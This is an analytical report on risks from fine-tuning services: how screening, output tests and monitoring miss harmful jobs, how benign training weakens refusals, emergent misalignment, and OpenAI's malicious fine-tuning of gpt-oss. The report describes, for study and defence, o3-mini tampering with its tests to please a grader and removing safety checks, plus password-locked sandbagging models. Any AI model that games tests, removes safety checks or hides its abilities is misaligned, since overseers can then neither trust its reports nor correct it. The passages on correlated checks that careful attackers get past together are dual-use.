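This figure isn't comparable to the auditor's 56.2%, though the two look similar. Shenoy and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for this test, and they acknowledge that the method's rate is generally high. When a model has none of the habits used to train the add-on, it tends to report habits it doesn't have. The method may be most useful for suggesting what a human or automated auditor should test next.

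Other work looks at a model's internal activity. *CANARY* (2026) trained models on harmful medical advice, on a harmless change of persona, and on random text. The internal signal did not react to the persona or the random text, which is encouraging for honest customers, but these are only two kinds of harmless training, and a commercial service would see thousands. A test based on the models' answers detected the harmful training only when harmful examples made up a large enough share of the data.

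*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) presents a method for finding models that someone has tampered with through their training data, and tests it on a broader set of harmless models. The researchers ran the method three times on 48 clean models, each fine-tuned for a different task, and it wrongly flagged one, two and one of them. That is 4 false alarms in 144 tests, or 2.8%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 280 of every 10,000 honest jobs.

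Three of the four came from a single model. It had learned a task in which nearly every answer contained the word "record", which the base model never used when answering the same task. The method correctly detected a change, but one that the training was supposed to produce. Any detector that compares a tuned model with its base model has this problem, because customers pay for fine-tuning to change the model.

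### How screening should enter a judgment of risk

A provider that screens fine-tuning jobs can claim that fewer harmful ones succeed. It can't claim on that basis that its models are less capable. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

expected cases of serious harm = harmful attempts × share missed × chance that a missed model leads to serious harm

Screening lowers the share missed. Capability affects the last term, because a more capable model is more likely to help someone succeed. Suppose there are 10 harmful attempts, the screen misses 43.8% of them, and a missed model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to serious harm. The expected number of cases is

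10 × 0.438 × 0.001 = 0.0044

compared with 0.01 if the provider had no screening. If a stronger base model raises that chance to 1 in 100, the expected number becomes 0.044. To get back to the earlier level of risk, the provider would have to cut its miss rate from 43.8% to about 4.4%. The screen has not become any worse, but the same screen now leaves ten times as much risk.

For the same reason, a provider shouldn't use an imperfect screen to argue that U is small. U is a maximum, so a screen that misses four harmful jobs in ten leaves it almost unchanged. If each of 10 attempts independently had a 56.2% chance of being caught, the chance of catching all 10 would be about 0.3%. Screening could reduce U only if it stopped an entire kind of training almost without exception, and the provider would need strong evidence that it did.

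In OpenAI's framework, evidence about screening belongs in the Safeguards Report. For each safeguard, OpenAI promises to identify a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. One such measure would be the share of harmful fine-tuning jobs that screening misses. The Capabilities Report would still need tests of what tuned models can do.

Screening can also reduce the number of attempts. People may not try if they expect to lose their account or have had to prove their identity, and banning customers after a confirmed violation makes repeated attempts harder. These effects are difficult to measure because a provider doesn't see the attempts it has deterred.

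### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

OpenAI's process has several layers, and in its November 2026 overview OpenAI describes its approach to risk as "defense in depth". It is tempting to multiply the miss rates of the layers. If data screening, the test of the tuned model and monitoring each missed 38% of harmful jobs, all three together would seem to miss only

0.38 × 0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 5.5%

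This is correct only if the checks fail independently, so that a job that has got past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. In general, the chance of getting past two checks is

P(missed by both) = P(missed by A) × P(missed by B, given that A missed it)

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much correlated failures can matter. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in only one of 10 billion cases if they failed independently. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail 10% of the time, the same as one protection alone.

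Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. Imagine 100 harmful jobs, of which 80 are crude and 20 are careful. Each of three checks misses 25% of the crude jobs and 90% of the careful ones, so each misses 38% overall. Even if the checks fail independently within each group, the number that get past all three is

80 × 0.25³ + 20 × 0.90³ ≈ 1.3 + 14.6 ≈ 16

Multiplying the overall rates predicted that between five and six jobs would get through. Nearly all the jobs that get through come from careful people, who may also be the most capable of doing serious harm.

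Checks on fine-tuning jobs are likely to share weaknesses. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research showing that harmful jobs can get past data screening, tests of the tuned model and output filters all at once. If a provider uses the same definitions of forbidden content at every stage, anything those definitions omit will be missed at every stage. For example, the security company's model became better at finding software faults without producing any forbidden text, so more content checks would not catch it.

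Using AI models as judges can give the checks another shared weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program. Many of the versions failed in the same ways. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A provider that uses closely related models to read training files, grade answers and monitor use should therefore expect some harmful jobs to pass all three checks.

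Dung and Mai argue that a protection that fails in different circumstances from the others can be worth more than a stronger one that shares their weaknesses. An identity check is a weak protection by itself, but it doesn't depend on how a training file is worded. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge before and after fine-tuning would also fail in different circumstances from a content filter.

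The best way for a provider to find the combined miss rate is to create a varied set of harmful jobs, put each one through every stage in order, and count how many produce a usable model that monitoring then fails to catch. OpenAI and Microsoft give neither this figure nor the miss rate of any single check in their fine-tuning guides.

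## Behaviour that changes outside the task a customer trained for

Customers who mean no harm can still change how a model behaves outside the task they train it for. Most customers are presumably honest, so these side effects could reach far more people than the rare job intended to cause harm. Some training weakens a model's refusals. Other training leaves the refusals mostly in place but makes the model give harmful or dishonest answers to ordinary questions, which is harder for a provider to notice.

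### Ordinary data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported the ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo that Stanford HAI later summarised. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on harmless data from two public collections of general instructions with helpful answers. They trained Llama 2 on a third harmless set, made up of questions about images. Each model went through the data once.

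The researchers tested each model before and after training on 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful rating.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, collection A | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
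| General instructions, collection B | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Questions about images | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's message. Qi and colleagues kept each dataset's prompt the same before and after training. A provider that tests a customer's model with a different system prompt may therefore get a different rate from the one the customer's users will encounter.

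The models became consistently more likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests, so an average over all categories can hide a large change in one. Adding 250 examples of proper refusals to collection A reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

Data screening didn't stop OpenAI's service from training GPT-3.5 Turbo on both collections in 2023. A stricter screen would probably accept them too, since the problem isn't in any particular example. Testing whether the finished model refuses harmful requests should work much better. If a model complies with 31.8% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses 30 in a row is about one in 100,000 (0.682³⁰). OpenAI doesn't publish the pass marks that determine whether it would block such a model today.

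Newer models have the same weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a larger effect in three models that accept audio, where training on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers chose recordings that were close to harmful content, however, so this is nearer to a worst case than to a typical customer's job. Egler and colleagues trained a model on Kashmiri text through OpenAI's service, and it sometimes answered harmful requests, which is probably a milder example. None of these results shows how large the effect is in the leading models of 2026.

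Researchers have several explanations for why unrelated training can weaken a model's refusals. According to the review of earlier work in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, so unrelated training can easily disturb it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless training disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal, which would also explain why developers can restore refusals afterwards.

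Some honest customers want fewer refusals. A poison-control centre, for instance, might train a model to answer legitimate questions that the base model declines. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when this kind of training, with harmless requests and answers, also makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. A provider should include such jobs in its tests, because the customer is deliberately changing the behaviour that the provider's safeguards depend on.

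### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported a different side effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The data did not label the code as insecure. The tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also told users that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous suggestions to people who said they were bored. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

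Their control experiments, which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* summarises, narrow down the cause:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 requests answered with insecure code, without warning | About 20% |
| The same requests answered with secure code | None in testing |
| The same insecure answers, but the user asks for insecure code for teaching | None in testing |
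| Only 500 different insecure examples | Few |

In the teaching condition, which is the most informative, the model learned to produce the same flawed code, but its behaviour elsewhere didn't change, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Where behaviour did change, the model seems to have learned something from the context as well, perhaps that it was the sort of assistant that harms users without telling them.

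The 20% figure comes from a small selection of questions. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%, and the original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini was affected only when the researchers asked it for code. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) that the version of the study published in *Nature* reports rates of up to about 50% in newer and more capable models.

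More capable models may be more vulnerable to this effect, but the training data matters too. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model with only 14 billion weights could reach that rate while still writing coherently. A provider therefore can't assume its smaller models are safe.

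OpenAI's checks didn't prevent this change in behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepted the insecure code and gave them the tuned model. Researchers who posted a replication on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, obtained a model in the same way. OpenAI may have changed its checks since then.

A test made up of harmful requests would probably still miss much of the problem. The model trained on insecure code refused such requests much more often than a version trained not to refuse, and it declined to give the researchers a napalm recipe. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice until it gave misaligned answers to harmless questions. They then ran StrongReject, which measures resistance to harmful requests,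 and saw no strong sign of misalignment. OpenAI had published scores for GPT-4.1 on the same test.

### Whether the model was misaligned or only less restrained

The replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues for a less alarming interpretation, in which training on insecure code damages the later training that made GPT-4o a polite assistant, so the model falls back towards imitating internet text. The replicators asked the tuned and original models about religion and about what excites them when drunk, collected 100 answers from each, and had GPT-4o judge whether a human had written them. GPT-4o rated the tuned model's answers as far more likely to be human. Many were odd but harmless. For example, the tuned model proposed a global network of empathy centres when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

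One of the original researchers replied that the model trained on secure code had also become less coherent, but not misaligned. If damage to the later training were the whole explanation, the two models should have behaved more alike. The replicators had already acknowledged this problem, and agreed that it would be worth comparing the control models for human-like writing.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence that also counts against the simpler version of this view. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Beforehand, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of their test questions, but only in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same training. Losing safety training can't explain this, because the model never had any. But it did have other training as a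 chatbot, and damage to that training could still be part of the explanation.

The dispute has limited importance for a provider, because dangerous advice can hurt users whether the model has adopted a malicious character or just lost its restraint. But a provider does need to know if a model is giving bad answers because it has become incompetent, since that would require a different remedy.

### Wrong advice and faulty graders

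OpenAI's researchers extended the experiment beyond code. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained GPT-4o on each set separately and asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical.

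Training a model on wrong advice in any of the fields tested caused broad misalignment, whereas training on correct advice did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This makes training data hard to screen, because it may contain no forbidden content, and spotting a subtly wrong answer about brakes would take expert knowledge. Wang and colleagues warn that such data could get past safeguards, but they didn't test OpenAI's screening.

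They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They trained copies of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in four fields with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and trained other copies with a grader that rewarded accurate answers. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as they learned to satisfy the grader. Some described themselves in their chain of thought as having a "bad boy persona". A version of o3-mini without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version, which is the one customers normally start from.

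The result matters for reinforcement fine-tuning because a grader returns only a score. In the supervised experiments, another model had written the bad answers, so the tuned model could have picked up bad character from that model's text. The o3-mini experiment shows that this is not the only way it can happen. Screening only the customer's prompts would miss such a job.

Honest customers may accidentally reward wrong answers by writing a grader that the model learns to cheat. The researchers compared two versions of o3-mini, one that had learned to tamper with the tests for its programming tasks and one trained with a stricter grader that prevented this. By the end of training, the first version tampered about 80% of the time. Both versions scored 0% on the 44-question misalignment test, but the cheating version more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't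 have, and more often removed safety checks when that helped it reach a goal. It would therefore have passed even a good test for emergent misalignment, despite having become more deceptive.

### What changes inside the model

To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (2.1 million in this case), some of which people can interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after training on wrong answers, selected the 1,000 most interesting candidates, and then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behaviour changed.

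Ten features had the strongest influence. The most important, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several others involve sarcasm. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the bad ones because they would plausibly give such answers.

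Later studies mostly support this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the relevant internal pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which is better evidence that the pattern is a cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable, and proposes experiments that could distinguish between the two explanations.

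Providers might be able to detect misalignment from a model's internal features, without having to ask the model the right question. In the OpenAI study, misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature also perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models, but only among the models in that experiment, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. A provider would need to find out how often the feature also becomes more active after harmless fine-tuning, such as training a model to write crime fiction.

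### How easily further training reverses it

Emergent misalignment was easy to undo in OpenAI's experiment. Training on insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, so the researchers trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, it gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code.

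Rao and colleagues doubt that the repair is so reliable. When they alternated between training their model on bad and good financial advice, 40 good examples seemed to fix it, and it then resisted becoming misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They used one open model of moderate size, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result for GPT-4o, but a provider still shouldn't assume that adding a small set of good examples to every job solves the problem.

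In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), later harmless training only partly restored good behaviour. Repair also requires someone to notice the side effect first.

### How often honest customers would cause it

Most of these experiments used thousands of deliberately wrong answers written by a model. A real customer is more likely to have old support conversations, forum posts or company code, with mistakes scattered among good answers. The closest evidence for this case is in an appendix to the OpenAI study, where the researchers trained GPT-4o on human-written material, including real code with security flaws and solutions to mathematics problems with naturally occurring errors.

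Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but they also became incoherent. When the researchers excluded models above a set level of incoherence, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Flawed data led to only slightly worse results than good data, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, though they didn't rule out that human data can cause emergent misalignment. So an honest customer with a messy archive is probably at much less risk than the headline figures suggest, though a customer with a large set of confidently wrong answers from another model may be at more risk.

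Another risk is that training data written by a model can pass on that model's traits. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports on research in which these traits ranged from a liking for owls to violent tendencies, though the data never mentioned them. Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from ordinary training data often failed to remove it from the trained model. For two behaviours, having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts worked, but dropping those prompts didn't. Providers could therefore learn more by asking which model wrote a customer's data than by inspecting the data alone.

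Fine-tuning can also cause harm when the customer gets what it asked for. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmer models became more sycophantic, agreeing with users too readily. The instructions for rewriting the training answers in a warmer style required every factual detail to stay the same. A company that wants a friendlier support assistant might train a model this way. The training data and the model's answers could both fall outside OpenAI's and Microsoft's content categories, so both companies' checks would probably pass the model.

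### Testing behaviour before and after training

A provider that opens fine-tuning can't learn about these effects from its original assessment, because they don't exist until someone trains the model. It needs to run a sample of realistic jobs itself, with the methods and default settings that customers will use. The sample should include jobs for customer support, programming, professional advice and changes of tone. Some should use training data with a known share of errors, and some should be reinforcement jobs with imperfect graders. For each job, the provider would ask the base model and the tuned model the same questions.

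Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built EMERGE, the most complete test of this kind so far. Its 3,202 items cover eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. The team applied it to eight open models and 13 sets of training data known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

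To avoid false readings, Domingues and colleagues exclude test questions in the same field as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. They count only coherent answers, and track ability and refusals separately, so that they don't mistake confused answers for malicious ones. The control models showed almost no misalignment, which suggests that neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general caused the misalignment in the other models. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly across the eight behaviours, so a provider that reports only the overall rate may miss the change that matters for a given use.

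The number of test questions a provider needs depends on which ones it chooses. If a tuned model gives misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, 30 independent answers have about a 16% chance of including none (0.941³⁰), and 100 have about a 0.2% chance. But answers to the same few questions aren't independent, since a model may always answer some questions well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which might help providers choose better questions. Providers should also test with the customer's own system prompt and answer format, because GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when it had to reply in a format like the code it was trained on.

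Testing a sample of fine-tuning jobs works better for this kind of behaviour change than for dangerous abilities, because one customer's model with a dangerous ability can be enough to do the harm. With honest customers, the main concern is how many models go wrong and how many people use them. Even if a provider trained models on 60 randomly chosen kinds of job and none went wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, or 500 models in 10,000. To find those models, the provider would have to add a short test of ordinary questions to the checks it already runs on every tuned model.

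## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained and tested dangerous versions of the model, because it couldn't recall the weights after release. Wallace and colleagues, who did the work at OpenAI, call this method malicious fine-tuning. In the inequality S + U < T, they measured S + U directly instead of measuring S and guessing U. The tuned versions stayed below the High threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, though probably not by much in biology.

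### The assumed adversary and the training

The team imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This adversary couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. To simulate this adversary, the team used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system for its own reasoning models, which is probably better than anything most real attackers have.

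OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models, in two ways. One used further reinforcement learning to remove its refusals, which brought the refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without lowering the model's scores on general science questions. The other aimed to make the model as capable as possible in a single field. For biology, OpenAI trained it on specialist questions while it used a web browser. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a browser and a command line, after blocking websites that contained the solutions.

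OpenAI's framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues didn't train gpt-oss for it. They considered it far from High in that category, and doubted that a short round of extra training would help much because the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks. Their reasoning is plausible, but Genie's results with GPT-4o are a reason to check it.

OpenAI compared the tuned gpt-oss with its own o3, which it had judged to be below High. If the tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it should be below High as well. OpenAI also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, as a baseline for what people could already get from open-weight models.

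### A narrow margin in biology

OpenAI compared the models' scores in biology with those of human experts, most of whom had a doctorate and at least a year of laboratory experience:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | Answer questions on five stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
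| ProtocolQA | Find the fault in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the fault in a procedure that is not available online | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model was therefore good at answering questions. But it was still worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even though the team had noticed early in the project that this was its weakest area and added training aimed at it.

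The tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the gpt-oss model card, which covers the release version, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

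The tuned model performed below o3, which is not very reassuring by itself because o3 was already close to High in biology. An adversary who tuned the model slightly better than OpenAI's team did might have closed the remaining gap to High. But the tuned model had trained on material similar to some of the tests, so its scores may overstate how much it would help someone in a laboratory.

OpenAI also tried to limit the model's knowledge of biology. It filtered out hazardous material before the main training and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of o4-mini, which had been trained on the full amount, and compared it with gpt-oss. The two models had similar biology scores. The team took this to suggest that an adversary wouldn't gain much by quickly training gpt-oss on the missing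 text, though they also say further training on the filtered documents might have raised the scores.

Other open-weight models came close to gpt-oss on most tests, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological abilities that anyone could download. The true addition may be even smaller, because they hadn't fine-tuned the other models, whose worst-case abilities were probably higher than the comparison suggests. They also warn that if every developer asks only how much its model adds to the last one, a series of small steps could take open models past High without any single release seeming to matter.

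### Little gain in cybersecurity

The team kept the professional-level hacking challenges out of the training data and used them as the final test. According to OpenAI, the tuned model came within three percentage points of o3, though the training had added little. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. No model completed an attack on any of the networks, even when given a rough plan.

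The team tried other methods in case reinforcement learning was the wrong choice. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and had it pick the best of several possible next steps. None of these added more than four points. Allowing more attempts did help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for faults, but not while trying to stay unnoticed inside a live network.

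Most of the failures came from general weaknesses that had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, ignored hints, and gave up on promising approaches too early. Training on a few hundred hacking challenges was unlikely to fix weaknesses that had persisted through its earlier training. The browser didn't help either, as the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

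OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method before the release. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for training on this scale, so it thought reviewers would contribute more by examining the evidence than by repeating the work.

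METR's review had a narrow scope (METR, 2025). OpenAI would consider recommendations about bringing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, provided they concerned catastrophic risk and its staff could carry them out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's abilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also didn't consider adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

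METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. METR reports that its conclusions didn't change.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Seven concerned the effort to bring out the model's abilities, six concerned further tests, three asked for information and one proposed a safeguard. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent ones, which led to these changes among others:

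- OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again.
- It added the training on faulty laboratory procedures.
- It defined the adversary's resources more clearly.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability.

OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, although METR's table adds up to eight. Including those from SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, the reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It rejected three that reviewers had marked as urgent. The most important was to use stronger supporting software in every test. OpenAI had tried this in part of the study and expected little benefit from doing it throughout. But such software has greatly changed other models' scores, and the margin in biology was narrow.

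METR's remaining doubt was about the threshold. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. OpenAI's published descriptions of the expert scores are also inconsistent. It gives 54% as a benchmark for ProtocolQA, which it describes in the study as the 80th percentile of experts and in the model card as their consensus.

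This matters because so much depended on ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. Outsiders can see roughly how capable the tuned gpt-oss was, but they can't check how far it was from High because OpenAI has not published T.

### When fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability

When a team fine-tunes a model and sees little improvement, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. Researchers can separate these explanations by hiding an ability in a model, so that they know what a successful method should find.

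Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The models had about 7 billion weights, which is very small by current standards, but the experiment shows clearly when fine-tuning works.

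Recovering the hidden ability took little data when the examples were good. In programming and mathematics, where each answer is long, one worked example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

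Training on answers from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model surpassed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. This is a problem for testing the most advanced models, since nobody may be able to write examples as good as the model's best work. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 after training it on answers from an earlier Claude, which limits what that test could show.

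When the researchers had no good examples to train on, they rewarded correct answers instead. This recovered most of the programming ability, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model so weak that there were rarely any correct answers to reinforce.

OpenAI's study mostly avoided these two problems. Its supervised cybersecurity examples came from a stronger model than gpt-oss, and gpt-oss could already solve some of the challenges. The small gains are therefore reasonable evidence that gpt-oss had little hidden ability. They are weaker evidence about what a model could learn from better data, because experiments with password-locked models only test whether a method can recover an ability the model already has.

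Later experiments have made fine-tuning look less dependable. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found in 2025 that prompting and fine-tuning could reveal hidden abilities, but activation steering (adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs) could not. The newer paper reports an improved form of steering that matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. It recovered nothing from models protected by circuit-breaking, training that diverts a model's internal activity when it is about to use the hidden ability.

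*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on two versions of Mistral, an open model. The table shows accuracy after each attempt to recover the ability:

| Method | Password-locked (base, chat) | Circuit-broken (base, chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two prompting methods | 57.8%, 51.4% | 60.8%, 28.1% |
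| Better of two fine-tuning methods | 39.2%, 21.5% | 58.4%, 34.0% |
| The paper's own method of changing weights | 52.3%, 51.6% | 57.1%, 39.2% |

Here, prompting beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on password-locked models, the kind that Greenblatt and colleagues had needed only a few examples to unlock. Fine-tuning results also varied by more than ten points between runs in several cases. The two studies' results most likely differ because some locks are stronger than others, which Greenblatt and colleagues had warned would affect such results. An assessor doesn't know in advance what kind of lock, if any, a real model has, so it makes sense to try several methods, repeat each one, and use the highest score.

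### How far the method carries over to a hosted service

OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, a model that its customers could train. The early draft that METR reviewed contained preliminary results from these experiments, and METR also read transcripts from the tuned model. The published study includes o4-mini only in a version with its refusals removed. METR doesn't date the experiments, so they may have come after OpenAI opened reinforcement fine-tuning in May 2025. They do show that OpenAI could run such a test on a hosted model within about three months of that launch.

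A hosted service can reasonably be given a lighter test than released weights. The original service for o4-mini trained on single answers without tools, so nobody could have used it to repeat OpenAI's training with a browser or a command line. Cost would also slow an attacker down. At OpenAI's price of $100 an hour, a million dollars would have paid for 10,000 hours of training, or more than a year of one job running continuously, and a provider should notice a customer spending that much. Customers also never receive the weights, so METR's start-up couldn't publish its retrained model for others to develop further.

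However, limits on computing reduce U less than they seem to, because they mainly restrict specialised training. In biology, removing refusals and adding web browsing raised gpt-oss's performance more than specialised training did, and a customer can weaken refusals with a small dataset and connect a search tool to the finished model.

The power to withdraw a model also has a limited effect. It helps against a project that needs the model for months, but it can't take back instructions a user has already saved or a list of software faults the model has already found. The provider also has to notice the misuse before it can withdraw the model.

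The base model matters more than any of this. gpt-oss gained little in cybersecurity largely because it was a poor agent, and newer models are better agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A small U for gpt-oss is poor evidence about models like these, or about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity.

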